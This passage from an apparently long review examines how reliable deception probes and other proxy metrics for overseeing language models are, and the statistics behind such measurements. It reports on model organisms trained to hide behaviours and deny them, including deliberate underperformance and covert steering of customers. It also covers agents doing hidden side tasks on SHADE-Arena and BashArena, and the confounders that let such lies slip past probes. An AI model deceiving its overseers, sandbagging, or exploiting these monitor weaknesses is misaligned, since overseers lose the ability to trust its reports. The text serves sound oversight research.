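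The researchers kept only questions on which the assistant was right and the persona clearly wrong, and the first author checked them by hand. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted the model's consistent answer as an assistant, even if it suited the persona. They chose this definition because a false answer can harm a user regardless of why the model gave it.

They then tested nine probes from earlier research. When each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, six of the nine reached AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. But every false answer followed a persona prompt and every true answer followed the assistant prompt, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting the prompt. The researchers therefore put both the true and false answers after the persona prompt, as though the model had written both in character, so that a probe detecting only the prompt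 would score 0.5.

The AUROC of the Goldowsky-Dill RepE probe, which was trained on honest and dishonest instructions, fell from 0.862 to 0.438. Cooney and colleagues' Did-You-Lie probe reads the model's activations while the model answers the follow-up question "Did you lie?" Its AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.328. The AUROC of two other probes barely changed.

The probes might have failed under the persona prompt only because the inserted answer was one the model would not have written. To check, the researchers also inserted both answers after the assistant prompt, where the model would not have written the false ones. Did-You-Lie scored 0.991 and Goldowsky-Dill RepE 0.819, so insertion alone cannot explain the failure.

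### Three rivals to the truth

Under the persona prompt, the true answer is improbable, conflicts with the persona's beliefs and breaks the instruction to stay in character. Von Klinski and colleagues built a separate test for each of these factors, in which the factor always pointed away from the truth:

- **Likelihood:** The model sees a quiz in which false answers earn points and nearly all the earlier answers are false. By the last question, the false answer is always more probable than the true one.
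- **Persona belief:** The model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt states that the reply may agree or disagree with her.
- **Compliance:** The model must answer an arithmetic question in square brackets. The true answer breaks the rule, as in "(13)" for 7 + 6, while the false one follows it, as in "[11]".

The table lists AUROCs for how well probes ranked true answers above false ones on Llama 3.3 70B. It covers the six probes that had done well with separate prompts and a new probe the researchers trained.

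| Probe | Training examples | Separate prompts | Shared persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill RepE | Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Zou RepE | Honest and untruthful instructions | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Goldowsky-Dill Roleplay | Characters who are honest or deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
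| Did-You-Lie | Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Marks/Bürger Lie | True and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Cundy DolusChat | True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe | True and false statements, some against instructions | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Seven of the nine earlier probes, including two that are not in the table, scored below 0.2 on compliance. These scores are more informative than scores of 0.5 would have been. The DolusChat probe ranked the true answer above the false, rule-following one in only 3.2% of pairs and ranked the false answer higher in the other 96.8%, so it must depend on something that is correlated with false answers in this test. On ordinary data, where true answers usually also follow instructions, the same dependence would make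 the probe look accurate.

An inverted score alone does not show which rival variable a probe responds to, since an answer in the right brackets is probably also the more likely one. Did-You-Lie and Marks/Bürger Lie both scored 1.000 when likelihood ran against the truth, so likelihood alone cannot explain their failure on compliance. A score near 0.5 is harder to interpret, because the probe may respond to nothing relevant or two influences may cancel out.

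The probes' results under the persona prompt could reflect the persona's beliefs rather than a failure to detect lies. If the flat-earther sincerely believes that the Earth is flat, then calling it round is the lie, and Did-You-Lie's AUROC of 0.328 becomes 0.672. But the same probe scored 0.993 in the Nora test, where its scores tracked the truth rather than the persona's stated belief. If the probe does follow personas, it does so only when the model adopts one more fully than it adopts Nora.

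### A probe trained to resist the rivals

The new probe's training data broke the links between truth, likelihood and compliance, much as Devbunova's data had broken the link between evaluation and format. Von Klinski and colleagues started with true and false statements about cities and Spanish vocabulary, in affirmative and negated forms. They added questions about chemical symbols with an instruction to give the wrong answer, such as "always answer with No" when the correct answer was "Yes". In these examples, the true answer violated the instruction and was very improbable.

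The perfect scores on the compliance and likelihood tests are therefore unsurprising, as the researchers acknowledge. The score of 0.976 under the shared persona prompt is better evidence, because the probe's training data included no personas or conspiracy theories. However, the persona data tested truth against compliance and likelihood, the same two alternatives that the added questions had already covered.

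The added questions account for only part of the improvement. The original version of the Marks/Bürger probe, which reads activations at the last token of the statement, scored 0.607 under the shared prompt. Reading activations at the marker that ends the model's turn, with the same training statements, raised this to 0.898 but left the compliance score very low, at 0.164. Putting the statements into chat format changed little. The compliance score rose to 1.000 only after the researchers added the questions with conflicting instructions, which also raised the score under the shared prompt from 0.885 to 0.976.

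The new probe was less reliable on other models and personas. On Gemma 3 27B, it averaged 0.900 under the shared prompt, compared with 0.934 for DolusChat, and scored only 0.693 for the Harry Potter wizard. Fictional personas were the hardest on all three models. The researchers suggest that models are trained on so much text about these fictional worlds that facts about those worlds become entangled with facts about the real one.

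A probe can pass all three tests without measuring truth. On Gemma 4 31B, Did-You-Lie scored 1.000 on likelihood, 1.000 on persona belief and 0.990 on compliance. It also scored 1.000 with separate prompts, but only 0.171 under the shared persona prompt. The probe must have responded to some other variable that ran opposite to the truth under that prompt, and nobody had built a test for it. One candidate is whether an answer is in character, which formatting rules and Nora's private opinion barely affect.

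### Falsehoods that are not lies

Gupta and colleagues wrote prompts under which a model produces false or misleading text without trying to fool anyone. They labelled every response honest and counted how many each of two probes flagged. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had trained both probes on Llama 3.3 70B, one with honest and dishonest instructions and the other with role-play.

The role-play probe and the instruction probe both flagged between 87% and 100% of responses involving sarcasm, a game called "Wrong Answers Only", counterfactuals, and an actor rehearsing a character's lie. They did better on a translator rendering a lie into Spanish, a writing assistant paraphrasing one, and an alien describing the Earth, where they flagged fewer than 36%. In the medieval peasant setting, the role-play probe flagged 96% of responses and the instruction probe only 4%.

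Gupta and colleagues conclude that the probes respond to role-play framing, false content or deception as a topic, and cannot distinguish a lie from a line spoken in character. The high rates support this, but some of the low rates are less reassuring than they look. In the published example, the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country, so there is no falsehood to flag. The translator adds a note about the tone of the translation. The researchers averaged the scores over the whole response, so honest commentary like this could have diluted the signal from the lie.

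The peasant example also shows how much a probe's measured success depends on the label. Gupta and colleagues label intent to deceive, so they count an error when a probe flags a peasant's false beliefs, whereas von Klinski and colleagues label answers that contradict what the model would normally say, so they count a success when a probe flags a medieval physician's. Both choices are defensible, but no probe can satisfy both, and a developer who calls a product a "lie detector" has not told an overseer which one it is meant to detect.

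### One detector or several

The disagreement might arise because deception is several different things. Natarajan and colleagues tested this by training probes with 57 pairs of honest and dishonest instructions. Some pairs targeted particular types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment or dishonesty under pressure, while others varied only the wording.

Replacing the original probe with the best single alternative raised mean AUROC from 0.689 to 0.721, while choosing the best type-specific probe for each of the ten datasets raised it to 0.797. The largest gain was on the part of MASK where the original probe had done worse than chance. Instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised the score there from 0.374 to 0.697. On a dataset of straightforward lies, where the original probe already scored 0.984, the gain was only 0.001.

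The figure of 0.797 is optimistic, because the researchers chose each probe after seeing how it performed on that dataset. Their experiments with synthetic data suggest that matching the probe to the type of deception also helps when the type is known in advance. They recommend that organisations choose a probe for the kind of deception that worries them. This is sensible advice for prediction, but it does not establish that the probes measure deception. Each pair of instructions brings its own confounders, so a specialised probe may do well because it detects a particular type of deception or because those confounders happen to suit the dataset.

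### Lies that training produces

The most troubling case for an overseer is a model that has learned to conceal something without being prompted to lie. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 such model organisms from two versions of Qwen, each with a hidden behaviour that it denied when asked. One had learned to treat every user as female. It translated "I was very pleased" into French with the feminine "contente", and its written reasoning said that the user was female. When asked directly, it replied that it had no information about the user's gender. The translation and reasoning are better evidence that the model believed the user was female than a false denial alone, because the model used the belief in a task that did not ask about gender.

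Researchers first tested four detectors on prompted lies from 31 models, ranging from 2 billion to about a trillion parameters. The detectors were two activation probes, a classifier that used the probabilities of the model's answers, and a language model that read the written reasoning. All four did better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 between capability and detector performance. This suggests that a weak result on a small model need not carry over to larger ones.

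Trained lies were much harder to detect than prompted ones. Scores are balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on lies and accuracy on honest answers, where chance is 0.5. On prompted lies from the models that the organisms were built from, the detectors' median scores were 0.81–0.85. On the organisms themselves, the two activation probes and the probability classifier fell to 0.50–0.65, with Did-You-Lie the best of the three. The reasoning monitor reached 0.82, but the researchers had chosen organisms whose reasoning revealed the belief, which favoured the monitor.

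### *Telling FIBS*

Later in the year, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reported much better results on some of the same organisms. The group set aside intent and tried to detect knowing falsehoods, meaning statements the model believes to be false. They trained on cases where the conversation itself established the facts. If a tool's output shows that a test failed and the model tells the user it passed, the transcript is enough to label the statement, whichever model wrote it.

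This let them build a dataset of 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, balanced exactly between true and false and controlled for length and number of messages. In about three-quarters of the transcripts, the model gives an honest or deceptive answer, then replies "Yes" or "No" to a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" "Yes" is true only if the first answer was honest. Neither the reply nor the honesty of the first answer is enough to predict the label, so a probe has to combine them.

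The researchers trained four kinds of probe, ranging from combinations of linear probes to small neural networks that read many layers and tokens at once. To score a new transcript, they usually added a follow-up question, scored it once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and took the difference. The subtraction removes the effect of anything in the context, such as a persona or a tense subject, that raises both scores equally.

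The researchers tested the probes on SHADE-Arena and BashArena, two sets of tasks in which an AI agent uses software tools to do ordinary work and sometimes also carries out a hidden side task. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest language models that monitored the agents' actions. The difference was clearer when each monitor could wrongly flag only 1% of harmless steps. Under that limit, on Qwen3.5-397B, the largest Qwen model tested, the best probe's detection rate for steps after the side task began was 25 to 28 percentage points higher than that of the language model Kimi K3. Performance on SHADE-Arena was still rising when the researchers ran out of training data.

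The probes seem to have detected more than the instruction to carry out a side task, which was in the agent's prompt. The steps before an agent began its side task counted as harmless, and a probe that responded only to the instruction would have flagged them too, because the instruction was already present. The comparison with the competing monitors is still less favourable to the probes than it sounds, because those monitors could see neither the instruction nor the agents' reasoning. On BashArena, the researchers also had to ask specifically about "a hidden side task", because vaguer questions produced false alarms in long episodes. They warn that false positives may be a problem in real use.

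### Detecting what the transcript does not show

If the false statements in a probe's training data all contradict something else in the transcript, the probe could learn to detect contradiction rather than falsehood. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore also tested falsehoods that nobody could identify from the text. In one test, a model gave the same answer to a multiple-choice question ten times out of ten, and the researchers then showed it a hint that pointed to a different answer. For Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, the best probes detected almost perfectly whether the model's next answer matched its original one. In another test, Chinese models answered politically sensitive questions, and the AUROC for separating truthful from deceptive answers was at least 0.98 for every model except the smallest. The researchers used only answers that a judge had rated as clearly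 truthful or clearly deceptive, so including borderline cases would probably lower this figure.

They also tested eight model organisms with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. Each organism falsely denied having its own goal and truthfully denied having other organisms' goals. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight. It was 0.81 and 0.83 for the two organisms with beliefs about the user's gender, and 0.63 for the one that deliberately underperformed at mathematics.

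These results are hard to compare with the earlier ones. Balanced accuracy, unlike AUROC, requires a threshold, and the two groups used different probes, training data and scoring methods. Hollinsworth and colleagues also kept only lies that a monitor could recognise in the organism's reasoning. The larger probes are probably not the main reason for the improvement, because a much simpler method did equally well. The method was to ask the model whether it had responded truthfully and compare the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. Its median AUROC was 0.913, against 0.908 for the most complex probe. On the agent tasks, however, the probes clearly beat this method.

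Another possibility is that the probes respond to familiarity. Each organism had practised denying its own goal during training and was less likely to have encountered the others, so its own goal might produce unusual activations whether or not it believed it had the goal. The eighth organism provides a partial check. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained it to steer business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and to deny doing so, but to behave normally with customers on a free plan. With business customers, the probe caught 94% of the false denials while wrongly flagging 2% of honest ones. With free customers, it flagged only 2% of the same denials. The question and the model were the same both times, so familiarity with the topic cannot be the whole explanation. However, the model had practised the denial as a lie only with business customers.

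The researchers suggest that the model takes on a different persona for free customers, and that this persona does not believe it has the goal. They interpret the mathematics organism similarly. The probe's AUROC on that organism rose from 0.63 to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour, and they take the earlier low score as a sign that the organism did not believe it had the goal. That may be right, and they support it with evidence from a separate method of reading activations. But the example also made the denial contradict something in the transcript, which is what the probe had learned to detect. If a low score can always be explained by a missing belief, it is difficult to show that the probe has missed a lie.

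The Bird Labs result would count as a success if the probe is meant to measure what the model believes in its current role. It is a failure for an overseer who wants to know whether the model will ever promote Bird Labs, because the overseer can't tell from the free-plan conversations what happens with business customers.

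## Correlations produced by the analysis itself

A probe that responds to personas, prompt formats or answer lengths is detecting a real feature of the data. But a correlation can also appear between unrelated variables because researchers make many comparisons, choose which result to report, or compare quantities that drift over time.

### A dead salmon and a random network

*Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon* describes an experiment that Bennett, Baird and colleagues first presented in 2009. They put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They then tested each voxel (a small block of the scanned volume) for a change in signal while the photographs were on display. Several voxels in the salmon's brain cavity and a few in its spinal column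 passed the test.

A typical scan has about 130,000 voxels. The researchers used a threshold of p < 0.001, so a voxel with no real response had a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing, and about 130 voxels in a typical scan would pass by luck. No voxels passed after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeated the demonstration on BERT, an early language model from Google. The researchers randomized BERT's weights, so the network had learned nothing. They then gave it 300 sentences from film reviews, averaged the activations over each sentence, and tested whether these averages were related to the review being positive or negative. Several principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most) correlated significantly with sentiment, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance.

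A search like this will inevitably produce some hits by chance. Suppose a researcher tests 50 components at each of 13 stages of the network, which makes 650 independent tests, and counts p < 0.05 as significant. If no component is related to sentiment, the expected number of false hits is 650 × 0.05 = 32.5. Finding 35 would be unremarkable, but finding 100 would suggest that some were real.

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here the threshold becomes 0.05/650, or about 0.00008, which keeps the chance of any false hit below 5%. The stricter threshold can also eliminate real effects. A more lenient method limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false hits among the results that pass. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank k at which the p-value is no more than 0.05 × k/650, and accepts every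 result up to that rank.

Neither correction would remove the probe's success on the random network, because that success may not be due to chance. Random weights still turn different words into different activations, so a probe can learn which activations accompany "wonderful" and which accompany "awful", and use them to classify new sentences. The correlation between activations and labels is real and has a common cause, since the reviewer's opinion influences both the label and the choice of words. But it doesn't show that the network has learned to represent sentiment.

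### Control tasks with random labels

A probe's accuracy therefore needs a baseline other than chance. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed one for probes that predict a word's part of speech. They worked with ELMo, a language model from 2018, and 45 part-of-speech tags. Their method has four steps:

1. Assign each distinct word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random.
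2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence.
3. Train a probe of the same design on the same activations to predict the random tags.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy of the original probe. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

The random tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can predict them only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. The table shows results for a linear probe and for small neural networks with one hidden layer.

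| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, far fewer hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural network learned an arbitrary list almost as well as it learned grammar, so its 97.3% accuracy on grammar is weak evidence about what ELMo represents. Shrinking the network barely reduced that accuracy and made memorising harder.

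Later researchers questioned how well the method separates the probe's effect from that of the activations. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb but always has the same tag in the control task, which makes the task an unnaturally simple test of memory. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the activations came from a random network. The control score therefore depends on both the probe's capacity to memorise and how easily it can identify words from the activations.

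The method works well when researchers know exactly which state a network should be tracking. *Refit the Probe* (2026) used it on small networks trained on artificial tasks, including parity, where the network must track whether a count is odd or even. Control probes scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes scored at least 99.97%, a gap too large for memorisation to explain.

A confounder can produce high selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, states that high selectivity indicates that the activations genuinely encode the target property, which is too strong for most proxy metrics. Devbunova's standard probe was responding to format when it classified multiple-choice rewrites of ordinary messages as evaluation. It would probably still have shown high selectivity on a control task, because multiple-choice templates predict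 the real labels but would not predict labels drawn at random for each prompt.

### Randomised networks

The other baseline keeps the labels and randomises the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this into a significance test. Researchers create B copies of the network with random weights, train a new probe on each, and calculate:

p = (1 + number of random copies whose probe scores at least as well as the real one) / (B + 1)

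If none of 100 random copies matches the trained network, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. If seven do, p is 8/101, or about 0.08.

The researchers applied the test to sentiment probes on the trained version of BERT, using 1,000 sentences. Probes at every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the 100 random copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random copies. Hewitt and Liang had found something similar with ELMo, where a linear probe on an untrained network reached 96.3% accuracy, less than a percentage point below a probe on the best trained layer.

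BERT may still represent sentiment despite these results. Its gap over the random copies widened in later layers, and a larger sample might have made the gap significant. The baseline shows how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the words alone, before any learned computation. In a third experiment, the researchers used the language model Pythia-160m to predict the locations of places from their names. The initial word vectors explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. By the final layers, the trained network did significantly better than networks that kept those vectors but had random layers above them, so training had added some information about geography.

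A deception probe that does no better than its random copies may still help an overseer predict deception. But it would provide no evidence about the model's internal state, and a classifier that reads the text directly would probably work as well.

### Four ways an explanation can fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes four kinds of failure, and each needs a different remedy.

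Estimation error is the difference between the result from a finite sample and the result unlimited data would give. The salmon's active voxels were errors of this kind. A longer scan would shrink the chance differences, but about as many voxels would still pass the same significance threshold, so the remedy was to correct for the number of tests.

Misspecification means that none of the explanations being considered fits. Suppose a model is deceptive when exactly one of two activations is high, and honest when both are high or both are low. No weighted sum of the two activations separates the two cases, so a linear probe would fail however much data it had. The researcher would need a different type of probe.

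Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit the data equally well. In Jayabahu's game, conversations with rivals settled what the probe had learned, but a million more conversations with allies would not have. Redundant causal pathways create the same difficulty for experiments that intervene on a network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves that if some explanation fits perfectly, adding new kinds of test can only reduce the number of perfect explanations or leave it unchanged.

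The last failure is that the measured quantity doesn't support the claim, as when someone takes a probe's accuracy on a randomly initialized BERT as evidence that the network uses sentiment.

The researchers consider non-identifiability the root of most problems in interpretability. Their demonstration seems closer to a mismatch, because the probe's accuracy was unambiguous. For proxy metrics, the distinction determines what to do next. Collecting more of the same data reduces only estimation error, and it can make results affected by the other failures look more convincing by shrinking the error bars.

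### Choosing the best layer afterwards

Researchers rarely know in advance which layer of a network will contain the signal they want, so they often try all of them and report the best. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined a common score for evaluation awareness that works in this way. As Heidari and colleagues did, researchers get a direction at each layer from the average difference in activations between evaluation and deployment prompts. They then use the directions to rank new prompts and report:

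score = the largest value of |AUROC − 0.5| at any layer

Even a meaningless direction scores above zero on this measure. If it has a 5% chance of landing more than 0.1 from 0.5 at each layer, and there are 30 independent layers, the chance that it does so in at least one is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 5%.

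Bennett and colleagues distinguish this problem from multiple comparisons. Even when an effect is real, chance usually inflates the score of the layer that comes out best. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the layer on one set of data and reporting its score on another.

Noël instead put meaningless directions through the same procedure. Archit Manek had computed the original directions from 204 pairs of prompts. Noël reversed the difference within each pair at random, which removed any consistent relation to evaluation, and again took the best layer. The resulting directions reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores. For the largest model, Qwen2.5-7B, the published score was 0.190, while the meaningless directions averaged 0.220 with one prompt layout and 0.203 with another.

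Choosing the best layer explains only part of this. The test set compared synthetic multiple-choice questions with real user requests, and a classifier based only on which words each prompt contained separated them with an AUROC of 0.993. When two groups differ in so many ways, an arbitrary direction will often separate them to some extent.

Other findings remained after correction. Maheep Chaudhary and colleagues had reported a correlation of 0.600 between this type of score and model size across 15 models, and it was still 0.561 after Noël subtracted what layer selection alone would produce. Noël did not have the data to run the stronger check with meaningless directions on those models.

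### Prompts as a sample

Chaudhary and colleagues found that larger models scored higher, whereas Manek found that they scored lower. Noël suspected that the wording of the prompts could explain the difference, and wrote six ways of telling a model that it was being evaluated and six ways of telling it that it was deployed. Noël placed identical tasks inside each of the 36 possible pairs, then scored four Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on every pair.

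The correlation between score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 across prompt pairs, and was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. When the evaluation prompt was a notice that human supervisors were watching, the correlation was +0.94 if the contrasting prompt was about an agent midway through a user's job, and −0.82 if it was about a private everyday chat.

A correlation across four models can easily be noise. To check, Noël split the test questions into random halves and calculated the relationship with model size in each half. The two sets of results correlated at 0.776 across the 36 pairs, so most of the variation came from the prompts rather than the choice of questions.

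Researchers usually treat test questions as a sample from a larger population, and know that ten questions are too few. They seldom think of the prompt that way, although it is also one of many possible wordings. In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark criticised language researchers for similarly drawing conclusions about language in general from the particular words they had tested.

Noël used a formula from educational and psychological measurement to estimate how reliably the scores rank models:

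reliability = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × prompt)/k + V(model × question)/n + V(rest)/(k × n)]

Here k is the number of prompt pairs and n is the number of sets of questions. V(model) is the variance due to lasting differences between models. V(model × prompt) is the variance due to prompts raising some models' scores more than others', and V(model × question) is the equivalent for questions. A prompt that raised every model's score equally would not affect the ranking, so the formula has no term for that effect.

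Lasting differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the total variance. With one prompt pair and one set of questions, reliability was 0.018, against a conventional target of 0.80. Unlimited questions would raise it only to 0.021, because the variation between prompts would remain, while unlimited prompts would raise it to 0.541. Noël estimates that about nine prompt pairs would reach 0.80 if the models differed as much as published scores imply, but the measured differences were much smaller.

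The exact figures depend on four models from one family and on prompts that Noël designed to vary. Two other model families also gave both positive and negative correlations, and reliability across the three families ranged from 0.012 to 0.263. Some of the variation probably comes from confounders in the prompts, because a private chat and a long agentic job differ in many ways besides whether anyone is testing the model. Using many prompts helps with confounders specific to one wording, which tend to average out, but not with confounders common to all the prompts.

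### Series that rise together

Monitoring a model through a long conversation introduces another source of false correlations. Yule (1926), in *Why Do We Sometimes Get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, studied why quantities that change over time can correlate strongly without any meaningful connection. He considered two waves with the same period, a quarter of a cycle apart. Their correlation is zero over a whole cycle but close to 1 over a short stretch in which both are rising.

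Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, showed how badly standard tests can fail on such data. They simulated random walks, in which each value is the previous value plus a random step. *A Companion to Theoretical Econometrics* gives their results for 100 pairs of unrelated walks with 50 values each. A standard test should have found a significant relationship in about 5 pairs, but it did so in 77. The test assumes that the errors around the fitted line are independent. Random walks violate this assumption because each value carries over all the earlier steps, so two walks that happen to move in the same direction can appear related for a long time.

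Suppose that an overseer tracks a drift score, which measures how far a model's activations have moved since the conversation began, along with the model's error rate. Both rise by an average of 1 point per turn for 50 turns, and each has its own independent noise with a standard deviation of 5. The steady rise has a variance of (50² − 1)/12, or about 208, and the noise has a variance of 25. The expected correlation is about:

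208 / (208 + 25) = 0.89

The score looks like an excellent predictor, but any other quantity that rose steadily would do as well, including the turn number.

A common check is differencing, which replaces each value with its change since the previous turn. This tests whether errors jump on the same turns as the drift score. In this example, the steady rise becomes a constant 1, which cannot contribute to a correlation, and the noise in the two series is unrelated, so the correlation between the changes is about zero. Differencing also turns random walks back into independent steps, for which the standard test works properly.

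The drift score could still be useful even if differencing gives a correlation of about zero. If the model's internal state really did deteriorate by 1 point per turn and this caused the errors, and the drift score measured the deterioration with some noise, the data would look the same. Differencing would again give a correlation of about zero, because it removes any steady trend, including one that causes errors. It would also miss a jump in drift that did not lead to errors until five turns later. Subtracting a fitted straight line from each series has the same weakness, and it assumes that a fixed trend exists. *Trends versus Random Walks in Time Series Analysis* (Durlauf and Phillips, 1988) studies how regressions behave when that assumption is false.

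AI researchers can often do better, because they can run many conversations and compare them at the same turn. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used a similar approach to test probes that predicted success from activations at different positions in a model's written reasoning. Success rates varied with position, so a probe could have done well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among examples at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

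An overseer could test the drift score by shuffling the error labels among conversations at the same turn. If the real labels fit the score better than the shuffled ones, the score contains information about errors that the turn number does not. If they fit no better, the score may still measure a real deterioration that proceeds at the same rate in every conversation. To find out, the overseer would have to change the drift without changing the turn.

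## Turning a score into a verdict with a threshold

An overseer who watches a drift score, or any other proxy, eventually has to decide which cases to act on. Usually they choose a threshold and flag every case that scores above it. Studies of probes mostly report the AUROC, but even a high AUROC doesn't determine which threshold to use.

### Ranking cases and flagging them

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a probe gives every honest response a score between 0.10 and 0.30 and every deceptive one a score between 0.40 and 0.45. Its AUROC is 1, but a cut-off of 0.5 flags nothing. If we add 0.5 to every score, the AUROC is still 1 and the same cut-off flags everything.

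Two rates describe how a cut-off performs. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of deceptive cases it flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of honest cases it flags. Lowering the cut-off raises each rate or leaves it unchanged, so catching more deception usually means more false alarms. The AUROC is the average TPR across every possible FPR from 0 to 100%. Most of that range is irrelevant to an overseer because they could never review half of all honest transcripts.

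Two detectors can therefore have the same AUROC but perform very differently in use. Suppose detector A scores half of the deceptive responses above every honest one but cannot distinguish the other half from honest responses. Detector B scores half of the honest responses below every deceptive one but cannot distinguish the other half from deceptive responses. Both have an AUROC of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. At an FPR of 1%, detector A catches 50.5% of the deceptive responses and detector B catches 2%. Similarly, in Hollinsworth and colleagues' agent tests, the gap between probes and language-model monitors was much clearer at an FPR of 1% than in their AUROCs.

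### Bayes' rule and rare deception

The proportion of flags that are correct also depends on the base rate p, the share of all cases that are deceptive. Bayes' rule combines the three quantities:

P(deceptive | flag) = (TPR × p) / [TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)]

Suppose a developer has one million transcripts, of which 100 are deceptive, and a detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1%. The detector flags 95 of the 100 deceptive transcripts and 9,999 of the 999,900 honest ones. Only 95 of the 10,094 flags, or 0.94%, are correct.

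This would be an outstanding detector by the standards of published research. If the honest and deceptive scores each follow a bell curve with the same spread, these rates imply an AUROC of about 0.998. The detector's precision (the share of its flags that are correct) would be 99% on a test set in which half of the transcripts are deceptive, but the same detector's precision would be 49% at a base rate of 1%. A developer who reports precision on a balanced test set therefore tells an overseer very little about precision in use.

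The rule is easier to apply in terms of odds:

odds after a flag = odds before × (TPR / FPR)

Here TPR/FPR is 95, so a flag raises the odds of deception from 1:9,999 to about 1:105. A flagged transcript is much more likely than average to be worth reading. In a set of a million transcripts, someone who spent five minutes on each flagged one would find 95 cases of deception in about 840 hours. But a flag alone is a very poor reason to conclude that the model deceived anyone.

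Running a second detector on the flagged transcripts can help. If it has the same rates as the first, it will flag about 90 of the deceptive ones and 100 of the honest ones, so nearly half of the remaining flags will be correct. This assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. Two probes that both react to role-play would flag many of the same honest transcripts, so the second would add little.

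It is also hard to show that a detector's FPR is low enough. For half of the flags to be correct in this example, the FPR would have to be about 1 in 10,500. A developer who tests 1,000 honest transcripts and gets no false alarms can conclude with 95% confidence only that the FPR is below about 0.3%, which would allow up to 3,000 false alarms per million honest transcripts. In their checklist for misalignment research, Gupta and colleagues ask researchers to state the base rate, to discuss statistical significance when there are only a few positive cases among many negatives, and to report the exact decision rule, including how it treats scores on the boundary.

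The best cut-off depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing a deception is 500 times as bad as reviewing a transcript needlessly, any transcript whose probability of deception is above 1/501, or about 0.2%, is worth reviewing. If the response to a flag is to shut down a service that people rely on, false alarms do far more harm, and the probability has to be much higher. The same score can therefore have several cut-offs, each for a different action.

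### When the scores shift

This rule needs a probability. A raw score must first be converted into one through calibration, which compares scores with outcomes in a sample of known cases. Calibration assumes that a given score will correspond to the same probability later.

The table shows how the detector above performs if every score rises or falls by one standard deviation after calibration but the cut-off stays the same. It again assumes bell curves of equal spread and one million transcripts, 100 of them deceptive.

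| Shift in all scores | TPR | FPR | Correct flags | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down by one standard deviation | 74% | 0.04% | 74 | About 440 |
| None | 95% | 1% | 95 | 9,999 |
| Up by one standard deviation | 99.6% | 9.2% | Nearly 100 | About 92,000 |

The AUROC is the same in every row because the shift doesn't change the order of the scores. A developer who checked only the AUROC after a model update would see no problem.

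Such a shift in scores could come from a new system prompt, a new version of the model or a different mix of users. Response length can also cause one when a detector averages its score over the whole response, because honest text can dilute a short lie, as Gupta and colleagues warn. Suppose the ten tokens of a lie each score 5 and all other tokens score 0. The average is 2.5 in a 20-token response but 0.25 in a 200-token one, so a threshold of 2 would catch the lie only in the shorter response.

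If deception is rare, an overseer can correct the FPR without any labels, because nearly all transcripts are honest and a cut-off that flags 1% of recent transcripts therefore has an FPR of about 1%. But this doesn't restore the TPR. Suppose a new model's lies produce a weaker signal in its activations, so the detector catches 50 of the 100 deceptive transcripts instead of 95. Total flags would fall only from 10,094 to 10,049, a drop nobody would notice. Detecting this kind of failure requires fresh examples of known deception from the new model.

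### Reverse inference in neuroscience

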